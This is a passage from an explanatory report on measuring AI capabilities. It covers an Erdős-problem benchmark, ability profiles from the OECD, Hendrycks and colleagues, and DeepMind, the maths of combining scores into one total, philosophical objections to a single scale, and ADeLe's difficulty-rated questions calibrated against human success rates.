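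The count had risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these were solved through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but solutions from outside Epoch don't count towards a model's score.

Lean removes any doubt about whether an accepted proof is correct, but it also requires the model to write the proof in Lean, so a model could have the right idea and still score zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI proof that filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

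### Creativity, search or money

The budget clearly matters, since Astra solved three of its five problems only with more than $300. It solved the other two in every attempt, six out of six and four out of four, always for less than $300. The other four models failed at both with the same allowance, which suggests a real difference in ability. Extra attempts didn't help with most of the remaining problems. Astra tried 56 of them between two and five times each and solved none.

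Search is harder to separate from creativity. The agent can try thousands of steps and keep only those that Lean accepts, but mathematicians also discard most of what they try. The solution to problem 548 shows the difficulty. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, as long as *n* is at least *k*.

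Astra's proof lists the points in every possible order and counts the cases in which the first point in the list is joined to the point in position *j*, for every *j*. If the graph has *m* edges, there are 2m(n − 1)! such cases. The proof then shows that a graph lacking some tree with *k* points can have at most (k − 2)n! of them. So for such a graph

2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

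Any graph with more edges must therefore contain the tree. The proof counts one thing in two ways, which is among the oldest methods in this part of mathematics. The new idea was what to count, which people had apparently missed for over sixty years.

The proof is equally valid whether one calls that a creative insight or a lucky variation on a standard method. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that a solution's correctness doesn't show how much of it is new, and say that experts will need time to decide. Astra produced six solutions to problem 74 in repeated runs, and Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that these used three distinct arguments, which hints that Astra was not simply repeating one memorised answer.

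A human baseline is harder still to set. People score zero on these 68 problems because Bloom took only problems that nobody had solved. That left out another 565 on his website that had already been solved, many of them by people. A score of two for AI and zero for humans would therefore mean very little. Giving mathematicians the same $300 wouldn't help much either, because it would buy only a few hours of their time on questions that some of their colleagues have been unable to answer for decades.

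First Proof, another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, offers a better starting point. Mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved but never published. In the second round, expert referees passed at least one AI solution for 7 of the 10 problems. Contributors could also record how long their own solutions took. This human baseline would still be high, because the contributors are specialists working on questions they chose.

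None of this tests the choice of question, which is often the harder part of research. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Researchers could compare people and AI on this by collecting conjectures from both, hiding the source, and seeing which ones other mathematicians take up. This might take a long time. For example, Erdős posed the first problem on Bloom's list in 1931, and Astra disproved it in 2026.

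## Profiles of many abilities and the problem of adding them up

The tests described so far each measure one ability or a few related ones, and a system can do well on one test and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of nearly 12 hours on software tasks but scored 0.50% on unfamiliar games. Several groups have therefore listed abilities and tried to rate AI on each. These ratings form an ability profile, which is a set of separate scores instead of a single total.

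Three of these lists come from Google DeepMind, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), and a group of 33 researchers whose first author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. All three include memory and problem-solving in some form, but they differ on creativity, planning and physical action. Anyone who wants to turn a profile back into one number also has to decide how much each ability should count.

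### Nine scales from the OECD

The OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 to help people outside the field follow AI's progress towards human skills. Specialists wrote a separate five-level scale for each of nine domains. Level 1 covers things AI has long been able to do, and a system at level 5 can replicate every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, a system must reliably do most of what the level describes.

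The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024. Four domains were at level 3: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other five were at level 2: social interaction; problem solving; manipulation (handling objects); robotic intelligence; and metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and critical thinking. Some of these ratings already look dated. The experts kept language models below level 3 in problem solving because the models were too brittle, but by 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro performed about as well as specialised planning programs. For its next edition, the OECD planned to review AI agents released in 2025.

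No single system had this profile. Each rating describes the best AI in that domain, which might be a language model, a game-playing program or a factory robot. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, only just reached level 3 in language and was at level 2 in social interaction. A factory arm can't hold a conversation. A person brings all nine abilities to the same job, so the ratings are better for describing the state of the field than for comparing one machine with one person.

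Levels aren't comparable across scales either. The OECD says all the ratings are 2 or 3 partly because the lower levels describe what AI had already achieved and the upper levels describe what remained. Hallucination, in which language models sometimes invent facts, is also addressed at different levels. Systems are expected to overcome it at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but to evaluate their knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale.

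The human reference group also differs between scales. In the full scales published by the OECD, level 4 in creativity matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators, but level 5 in vision is ordinary human sight. AI's level 3 in creativity and level 2 in robotics therefore don't show that it was closer to people in creativity than in physical work.

The evidence behind the ratings also varies. The vision rating is based on a sample of 120 applications, of which about half were at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The creativity rating is based on examples of what particular systems had produced, because no comprehensive benchmark existed.

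### Ten areas from a theory of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory from over a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

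Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten areas worth 10 points each. They scored two models, both now old.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
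| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage show why a profile is useful. This area covers learning something new and still knowing it later, and the sample questions ask about yesterday's conversation or a grocery list. Most people find this easy, so a test made only of difficult questions could miss the weakness.

A score of 100 is supposed to represent a well-educated adult, but it is unclear whether such an adult would get it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises this approach for naming its reference group precisely. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that earlier efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. That criticism seems fair, since the sample questions include one on the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and another on the role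 of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these, and they might score well below 100 on the whole test.

A list of abilities built by factor analysis could also omit one that every person has and every machine lacks. The method works from differences between people, so an ability that everybody has to about the same degree barely shows up in the data.

### Ten faculties from Google DeepMind

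DeepMind's list, published in March 2026, draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions, which direct behaviour towards a goal. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

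A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of adults it outperforms in a representative sample with at least an upper secondary education. The tests would be private, and an independent group would check them and the results. But so far, DeepMind has shown profiles of only three hypothetical systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

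Percentiles are easier to interpret than points or levels, but combining them can still mislead. DeepMind describes a system above the human median in all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people it outperforms at memory are not all the same people it outperforms at reasoning.

Suppose that scores on each of the ten faculties follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5. A system exactly at the median on all ten would then beat one person in 11 at everything and lose to one in 11 at everything. The other 82% of the sample would be better than the system at some faculties and worse at others, so whether it is ahead of them would depend on the faculty chosen.

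### Where creativity, planning and physical action belong

| | OECD | Hendrycks and colleagues | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Its own scale | No area of its own; listing uses for a pencil counts as memory retrieval | Left out, with related abilities under other faculties |
| Planning | Part of problem solving; long projects appear under robotic intelligence | 1 point in 100, under on-the-spot reasoning | Part of executive functions |
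| Physical action | Two scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence | Left out | Motor control, under generation |

Level 3 of the OECD's creativity scale requires outputs that are valuable, novel and surprising. Its example is AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself board games and found strategies that surprised experts. The OECD calls language models "typical level 2 systems" because they learn from human writing and supposedly can't produce anything substantially different from existing human knowledge. That reason looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has proved a conjecture open for over sixty years, although the proof used an old method.

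The OECD's highest example of machine creativity is AlphaZero, whose strategies were valuable because they won games. Their success can therefore be checked without a panel of judges, in the same way as a plan's.

DeepMind gives two reasons for leaving creativity out. Judgments of whether a creative product is good are highly subjective and vary by field. Producing things that are both novel and good may also be a general feature of intelligent behaviour, in which case a separate creativity score would count the same ability twice. For example, AlphaZero's surprising winning strategies could count as problem solving just as easily as creativity. DeepMind does include some components of creativity, placing switching between ways of thinking under executive functions and inventing scientific hypotheses under problem solving.

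Subjectivity is a weaker reason for singling out creativity. DeepMind's social cognition includes responding appropriately in social situations, and people disagree about that too.

Hendrycks and colleagues ask the AI to list as many uses of a pencil as possible. Creativity researchers use nearly the same test, the Alternative Uses Task, but Hendrycks and colleagues count it towards "fluency", the ease of retrieving ideas from memory, for which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 4 points out of 6. The same task can therefore be evidence of different abilities on different lists. Counting the uses also doesn't measure how original they are.

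Planning is worth a tenth as much as speed on the same list, and GPT-5 received full marks for it. The sample question asks for a 14-day trip with 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik, counting each day of travel towards both cities. London must come in the middle because only London has direct flights to both other cities. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, so Bucharest comes last. This plan is very short, so a model could earn the planning point and still lose track of its orders after 18 days of running a vending machine.

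The OECD calls planning programs superhuman in narrow fields such as logistics, yet puts them at level 2 in problem solving. The two judgements are compatible because systems rate higher on the scale if they can cope with less orderly problems. A planning program needs somebody to write out the facts, actions and goal beforehand, while a system at a higher level has to work these out from an everyday description or a messy social situation.

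Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of a robot's motors and sensors. The household robot contests suggest that this line is hard to draw. People did the chores with the same grippers that the AI systems handled clumsily, so they had a skill the AI systems lacked, and a measure that excludes movement misses that skill. DeepMind includes motor control but distinguishes it from deciding what to do, so the two can at least be scored separately.

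Testing memory raises a similar difficulty over what counts as part of the mind. DeepMind wants to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but acknowledges that letting a system search the internet for historical facts would test its search skills instead of its memory. Likewise, an agent that writes down a grocery list and looks it up the next day hasn't shown that it can remember the list, though this wouldn't matter to an employer as long as the agent bought the right groceries.

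### How a total can reverse a ranking

Suppose one system scores 90, 90 and 10 on three abilities and another scores 60 on all three. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, puts the uneven system ahead by 63.3 to 60. The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which gives

∛(90 × 90 × 10) = 43.3 and ∛(60 × 60 × 60) = 60

so the even system is now well ahead.

Both averages belong to one family. For *n* scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

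M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives the uneven system only 24.5. As p falls further, the result approaches the system's lowest score, 10. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness.

The right choice depends on how the abilities work together. If they belong to separate jobs, and a person can take over the job the machine does badly, the arithmetic mean is reasonable. If every job needs all three, the weakest ability matters most. For example, a taxi driver who knows every street but can't see can't do the job. Changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the type of average. Even with the arithmetic mean, the uneven system falls behind if the third ability counts for more than 37.5% of the total.

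Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this to a slightly different version of the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 gets 58% with the arithmetic mean, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. Fourati prefers the average over all values of p from −1 to 1, which is 24%. The argument for a stricter measure is that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, so a system with no lasting memory shouldn't be scored as halfway to general intelligence.

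The 16% figure depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, apparently a millionth of full marks. With the published scores, that floor gives a geometric mean of about 15%. A floor of 1% would give 39%, although no memory test is likely to be precise enough to distinguish the two floors. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60% and its geometric mean from 15% to 54%.

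Fourati supports the 24% figure by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are in different units, and another test would have given a different match.

Weighting areas equally also requires a judgment about what counts as one area. The same answers from GPT-5 would have given it a total of 61% if Hendrycks and colleagues had combined memory storage and retrieval into one area, and 47.5% if they had split memory storage into three areas, one for each kind.

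The definition of AGI avoids most of this problem, because a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks on every ability, whatever the weights or type of average. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that the models tested in 2025 fail this standard because it requires parity across the whole profile. That conclusion doesn't depend on how the scores are added up, but the claim that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI does.

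### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no formula could solve the problem of adding up abilities. They first object to using "human level" as the standard. That standard shifts, because people tend to stop treating a skill as a sign of intelligence once machines have mastered it, as happened with chess. It is also vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be an about equally plausible model that gives it a very different score.

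They also call the standard arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody proposes to measure machines against apes. A test based on human abilities will favour what people happen to be good at, such as language, over what they find hard, such as abstract logic. This is as unfair as judging people by dolphins' ability to cope in the sea.

These objections reflect a doubt that "general intelligence" names one real thing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to weight the environments and add up performance across them. They expect AI to be a "strange" intelligence that does some things far better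 than people and makes mistakes that few people would. On this view, a high IQ score would not show that a machine has general intelligence, and one absurd mistake would not show that it lacks it, any more than optical illusions show that people do.

The complaint about shifting standards is the easiest to answer, because researchers can write the standard down before machines reach it, as Hendrycks and colleagues tried to do. Being centred on people is also not much of a fault when the purpose is to compare machines with people. For example, an employer replacing a clerk with a machine has no reason to care that neither can navigate by echo.

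The argument about weights is harder to escape, but it doesn't make every total useless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rule out only a total that is right for everybody. A consumer price index combines bread, rent and train fares into one number, even though that number isn't a natural quantity. It works because household spending supplies the weights. An employer could likewise weight each ability by how much of the job depends on it, while someone assessing danger might look only at the two or three abilities that an attack requires. These totals would differ, but each could be right for its purpose.

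Some comparisons need no weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten areas, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Comparisons between people and machines are rarely this simple, because each is usually better at something.

### Why models' scores rise together

If abilities were correlated strongly enough, most reasonable choices of weights would give the same ranking, and the philosophers' objection would matter much less in practice. Fourati notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, which is why psychologists put general intelligence at the top of their theory.

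Similarly, language models that do well on one standard benchmark usually do well on others. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of software tasks, a single ability score for each of 26 AI systems closely matched METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. When benchmark scores are strongly correlated, replacing one benchmark with another barely changes how the models rank. A single number can therefore be quite informative for comparing models with one another.

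It doesn't follow that people belong on the same scale. These invented scores show why:

| | Mathematics | Remembering yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 5 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 |
| Model C | 80 | 15 |
| Person | 40 | 95 |

Across the three models, the two abilities are perfectly correlated. Model C comes first and Model A last with any weights at all. The person's place is another matter. If mathematics has weight *w* and memory has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

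Model C: 80w + 15(1 − w) = 15 + 65w

Person: 40w + 95(1 − w) = 95 − 55w

These are equal when *w* is 2/3, so the person beats the best model only if mathematics counts for less than two thirds of the total. Someone who knew only the person's mathematics score and relied on the pattern among the models would predict a memory score of about 8.

The correlation among models may come more from how developers make them than from any single underlying ability. A developer who trains a larger model on more data tends to improve many skills at once. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children for a similar reason, since both increase with age, but it would be a poor guide to the vocabulary of an adult who had just begun to learn the language.

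The correlation among benchmarks also depends on which ones are chosen. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the research on human tests. They usually judge it from collections such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K, MATH, GPQA (difficult science questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). All of these consist of written questions with checkable answers, so a strong correlation among them is unsurprising and is little evidence of how well a model can remember a conversation or clear a table. When researchers tried something less like an exam, such as naming unrelated words, the largest models did no better than smaller ones.

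Even when correlation is strong, a single model can have an uneven profile. Model C in the example is excellent at mathematics and terrible at memory. Fourati found uneven results for Gemini 3 Pro and three other models across 17 real benchmarks.

IQ tests have the same limitation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that performance on IQ puzzles may correlate with other abilities in people, but stress that this is a correlation "in one species". To put people and models on a shared scale, researchers would first have to check for measurement invariance, meaning that a given score reflects the same abilities in both. ADeLe, the system for rating test questions, starts from what each question requires rather than from correlations between scores.

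### Measuring how fast a system adapts

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues for abandoning lists of abilities, because the number of possible skills is unlimited and nobody could test them all. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns new skills instead. Its goal is an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything they can do, and can also learn useful things that they can't.

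Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues because they think human intelligence isn't general. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

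Speed of adaptation appeals to employers whose work keeps changing, because a list of current skills doesn't show how long a system would take to learn the skills needed next year. The household robot trained on 200 demonstrations of cooking bacon still failed when the tray was on a lower shelf. The proposal is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't want to use human performance as the standard.

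Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They say an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. Their best example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The robot experiments give their prediction less support. In the butter-passing test, a version of Gemini made for robots did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-6 Astra, another general-purpose model, came close to a specialist system on the simulated household chores, though it took far longer. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system could keep up by developing specialised internal parts. That may well be true, but it makes the prediction hard to test, since any general system that outperformed the specialists could turn out to be a collection of specialists.

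The paper reports no measurements of adaptation speed and doesn't specify which tasks are useful enough to count. The choice of tasks would affect the ranking, just as the choice of areas affects a total. Averaging causes the same problem as before, for example if System A learns one task in an hour and another in 100 hours, while System B needs ten hours for each.

| | System A | System B | Faster learner |
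|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 50.5 hours | 10 hours | B |
| Average speed | 0.505 tasks per hour | 0.1 tasks per hour | A |
| Geometric mean of the times | 10 hours | 10 hours | Neither |

Comparisons of adaptation speed also depend on the unit. ARC-AGI-3, the closest to a test of adaptation speed among those described so far, counts only actions in the game, and by that count Astra with its memory features learned faster than the people did. Counting electricity or money could reverse the result. Hours would be ambiguous, because a machine can run a thousand copies of itself for one hour, which could count as either one hour of practice or a thousand.

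## Scoring abilities by the difficulty of the questions

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that knowing a high jumper cleared 85% of her jumps tells us little unless we also know how high the bar was. Profiles built from percentages have the same weakness, because a system that scores 80% on an easy reasoning test may reason worse than one that scores 50% on a hard test.

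ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates how much of each ability a question requires and scores a model by the level at which it starts to fail. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on 15 language models, none newer than early 2025.

### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics (marking guides) for 18 dimensions. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds. Five are areas of knowledge. The last two, Atypicality and Volume, are other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has already appeared online or in a textbook. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, and a level-5 task takes at least 16 hours. If a test counts ten simple sums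 as one question, answering it takes longer and gives more chances to slip, but only the Volume rating should go up because no single sum gets harder.

The levels run from 0, for questions that don't need the ability, to "5 or above". Each level has a description and three example questions. In one well-known puzzle, somebody moves Sally's marble while she is out, and the test-taker has to say where she will look for it. This question might be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

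To make the levels comparable across dimensions, Zhou and colleagues tied them to how rare success is among people. A question is at level *l* if a random group of 10^l people would contain somebody who can answer it at least 95% of the time, and smaller groups at lower levels would not. (The paper describes *l* as the highest such number, but it must mean the lowest, because larger groups are more likely to contain such a person.) If a share *p* of people can answer the question, the condition is

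1 − (1 − p)^(10^l) ≥ 0.95

For a group of 1,000, *p* has to be at least 0.3%, and for a group of 100, at least 3%. Level-3 questions are therefore ones that about 0.3% to 3% of people can answer. Zhou and colleagues used this as a rule of thumb when writing the rubrics and did not measure the actual percentages.

They collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate every question on all 18 dimensions. As a check, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per dimension and discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would give. Two raters would get about that figure if they typically differed by slightly less than one level. This shows that people and a language model can apply the rubrics in much the same way, though the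 check would have been stronger with raters who had not worked on the project. It doesn't show that people find the higher levels harder.

### From success rates to an ability

To score a model's knowledge of natural science, say, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions that make no higher demand on any other dimension. They then work out how often the model succeeds at each level and fit a logistic curve. Suppose the results are:

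| Level | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 25% | 1 to 3 |

Each extra level divides the odds by three, so this curve passes through all four points:

p = 1 / (1 + 3^(l − 4))

The ability score is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which here is 4. A model with this score still fails a quarter of the questions at level 3. (Zhou and colleagues calculate the score from the area under the curve, which gives almost the same number.)

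The ability score doesn't depend on how many questions the test has at each level. With 100 questions per level, the model in the example would average 60%. Adding 900 more questions at level 5 would lower its average to 36%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability score, would stay the same.

A model's ADeLe score also stays the same when other models join the comparison, because the difficulty comes from the rubrics and the curve uses only that model's answers. Many statistical methods instead estimate a question's difficulty from which systems solve it, as Nguyen and Fithian did for METR's tasks, so adding systems can change the estimated difficulties and every system's score. The choice of rater can still matter in ADeLe. When Zhou and colleagues used a small Llama model as the rater instead of GPT-4o, its agreement with the human consensus averaged only 0.74.

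### What the benchmarks demand

The ratings show which abilities a benchmark requires, so they can also be used to check its construct validity. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. A benchmark should cover a wide range of levels in the abilities it claims to test, with a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. On all other dimensions, its mean should be below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both.

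| Benchmark | What it claims to test | Where it covers a wide range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| LSAT | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading comprehension | Everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical knowledge and calculation | Attention |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |
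| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, picking out relevant information |

The LSAT may still require reasoning. A test whose questions all needed level-3 reasoning would fail the first condition, because the standard deviation of its levels would be zero. It couldn't show the level at which a model's reasoning fails. The second condition is a bigger problem for the LSAT, because a model could lose marks for not knowing something.

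The ratings help explain why some researchers report that language models can reason and others that they can't. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, but 13.3% on a set of hard Olympiad problems. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning, level 1 in logical and level 0 in inductive, while the hard Olympiad problems require around level 4 and sometimes 5. Both scores are what one would expect from a model with those abilities.

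### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small program for each model to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The program used the question's 18 levels and a rating of how hard its answer is to guess. When one question that the model got right was compared with one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 81% for tasks that were not in the program's training data and 75% for whole benchmarks that were not in it.

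A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but dropped to 79% on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics chip, while training the small program took about four seconds on a laptop processor.

This is good evidence that the ratings capture something real about difficulty. It is weaker evidence for the ability scores, because the program learns from the ratings and the model's past answers and doesn't need those scores.

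In the profiles, knowledge rose mainly with a model's size, whereas models trained to reason at length were better at logic, quantities and, more surprisingly, modelling other minds. The last result rests on only about 300 questions, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) cautioned in a preprint with the same title.

### Putting people on the same scales

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the rule of thumb about rarity with human data. They gathered questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, a public reasoning test called ICAR, and UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older people in Britain.

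None of the sources sampled the whole world, so Romero and colleagues had language models adjust the success rates. In one PISA question, pupils calculate how fast a man walks from the length of his steps, and 19% got it right. The language model had to estimate what percentage of everyone alive in 2025 would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and illness. If that share is *p*, the question's level is

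L = −log_B(p)

where B is the number of times rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, as the original scales assume, a question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2.

The estimates of B varied widely, from about 32 for Volume, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge to close to 1 for comprehension and spatial reasoning. If these estimates hold at the higher levels, only one person in a million can answer a question whose difficulty is level 4 in Volume (32⁴ is about a million), compared with one in several hundred for level 4 in knowledge. A model with an ability of 4 in both would therefore be much further ahead of people in Volume than in knowledge. But the estimates may be too rough to apply to the higher levels, because a level-4 Volume task takes a competent person a couple of hours, and surely more than one person in a million can manage that.

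The language models' adjustments are the weakest step. Romero and colleagues checked them by giving the models one subgroup's success rate, such as women's or one country's, and asking for the whole sample's. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for assuming that the subgroup's rate applied to everybody. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates, so the language models seem to have made the ordering of the TIMSS questions worse.

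Estimating the success rate of all the world's adults is harder still. In the check, each subgroup was part of the sample whose success rate the models had to estimate. People in the original ICAR sample were 26 years old on average, and about three quarters of them lived in the United States. Nobody has tested how well a language model can use their results to estimate the success rate of, for example, 60-year-old farmers who left school at age ten. Romero and colleagues use an even broader reference population, which includes babies and people with dementia. They acknowledge that the models' Western biases may carry over into the scales, and that errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance.

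Other researchers considered the worldwide estimates too fragile and used some of the same data to compare models with schoolchildren. They took 183 TIMSS questions for 13- and 14-year-olds and imagined two pupils. The median pupil solves every question that at least half of real pupils solved, and fails the rest. The strong pupil, meant to be at about the 80th percentile, solves every question that at least a fifth of real pupils solved. The researchers then gave each imaginary pupil an ability profile, as they would a model. The best language models overtook the strong pupil during 2023 and 2024 in all seven groups of dimensions where a comparison was possible.

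Real pupils are less consistent than these two. A pupil in the top fifth misses some easy questions and solves some hard ones. Guessing gives 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options, so the strong pupil could get credit for a question that real pupils answered worse than chance. These problems make it less certain when models overtook the strong pupil. But the models have kept improving since, so they are probably well ahead on questions of this kind. The comparison doesn't show how they would do against adults, or against people who know a subject well.

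### Where the scales run out

ADeLe has few questions at level 5 and none rated higher. The best models answer more than half of the level-5 questions correctly, so their curves cross 50% somewhere beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point to every curve, with zero success at level 20, and give it half the total weight. This hardly affects a weak model, whose curve is already near zero by that level, but a score of 6 or 7 depends partly on where they put the point. Such a score also mostly reflects how rarely the model fails questions it is able to answer, because the test has none that are clearly too hard for it. METR's task suite had the same problem.

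A very uneven profile causes a different error. Suppose a system has an ability of 6 in formal science, which includes mathematics, and 1 in natural science. It will probably fail a question that needs level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, because it doesn't know enough natural science. ADeLe counts this as a failure at level 4 of formal science and leaves the question out when scoring natural science. If 40 of 100 level-4 formal science questions were like this and the system solved the other 60, its success rate at that level would be 60%, even though its formal science was good enough for all 100. This error matters for comparing people with AI, as ADeLe is meant to do, because language models are more likely than people to have such uneven abilities.

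Prunty and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating all of a system's abilities together. For each ability that a question requires, they subtract the demand from the system's ability. In the example, the margins are 6 − 4 = 2 and 1 − 3 = −2. If strengths fully make up for weaknesses, the average margin is what counts. It is 0, which gives an even chance of success. If the weakest ability decides the result, the margin is −2 and the chance is

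1 / (1 + e²) = 12%

Their model can be set anywhere between these extremes. A failure on the mixed question then counts mainly against natural science, where it belongs.

ADeLe's questions are all in text, and models answer them without tools. No scale covers handling objects, seeing, or adjusting a plan as events unfold. Planning also lacks its own scale, although it draws on logical reasoning, and the Volume scale records task length. A model's profile would therefore have helped little in predicting whether the model would keep a vending machine stocked or notice that the person waiting for the butter had left.

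Creativity is missing too. The nearest dimensions are Verbal Expression, which includes producing ideas and stories, and a dimension for forming new concepts and drawing analogies. Atypicality describes how unusual the question is, not how original the answer is. The choice of questions excludes creativity even more firmly, because Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with several valid answers so that a program could grade the rest reliably. This rules out asking for unusual uses for a rope, for example. Models get credit only for matching the reference answer, not for originality.

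Zhou and colleagues invite others to add dimensions, and somebody could write a rubric for creativity. Rating how original an answer needs to be might be fairly easy, but fitting the curve would require judges to decide which answers had succeeded, and they often disagree about that.

### Matching abilities to jobs

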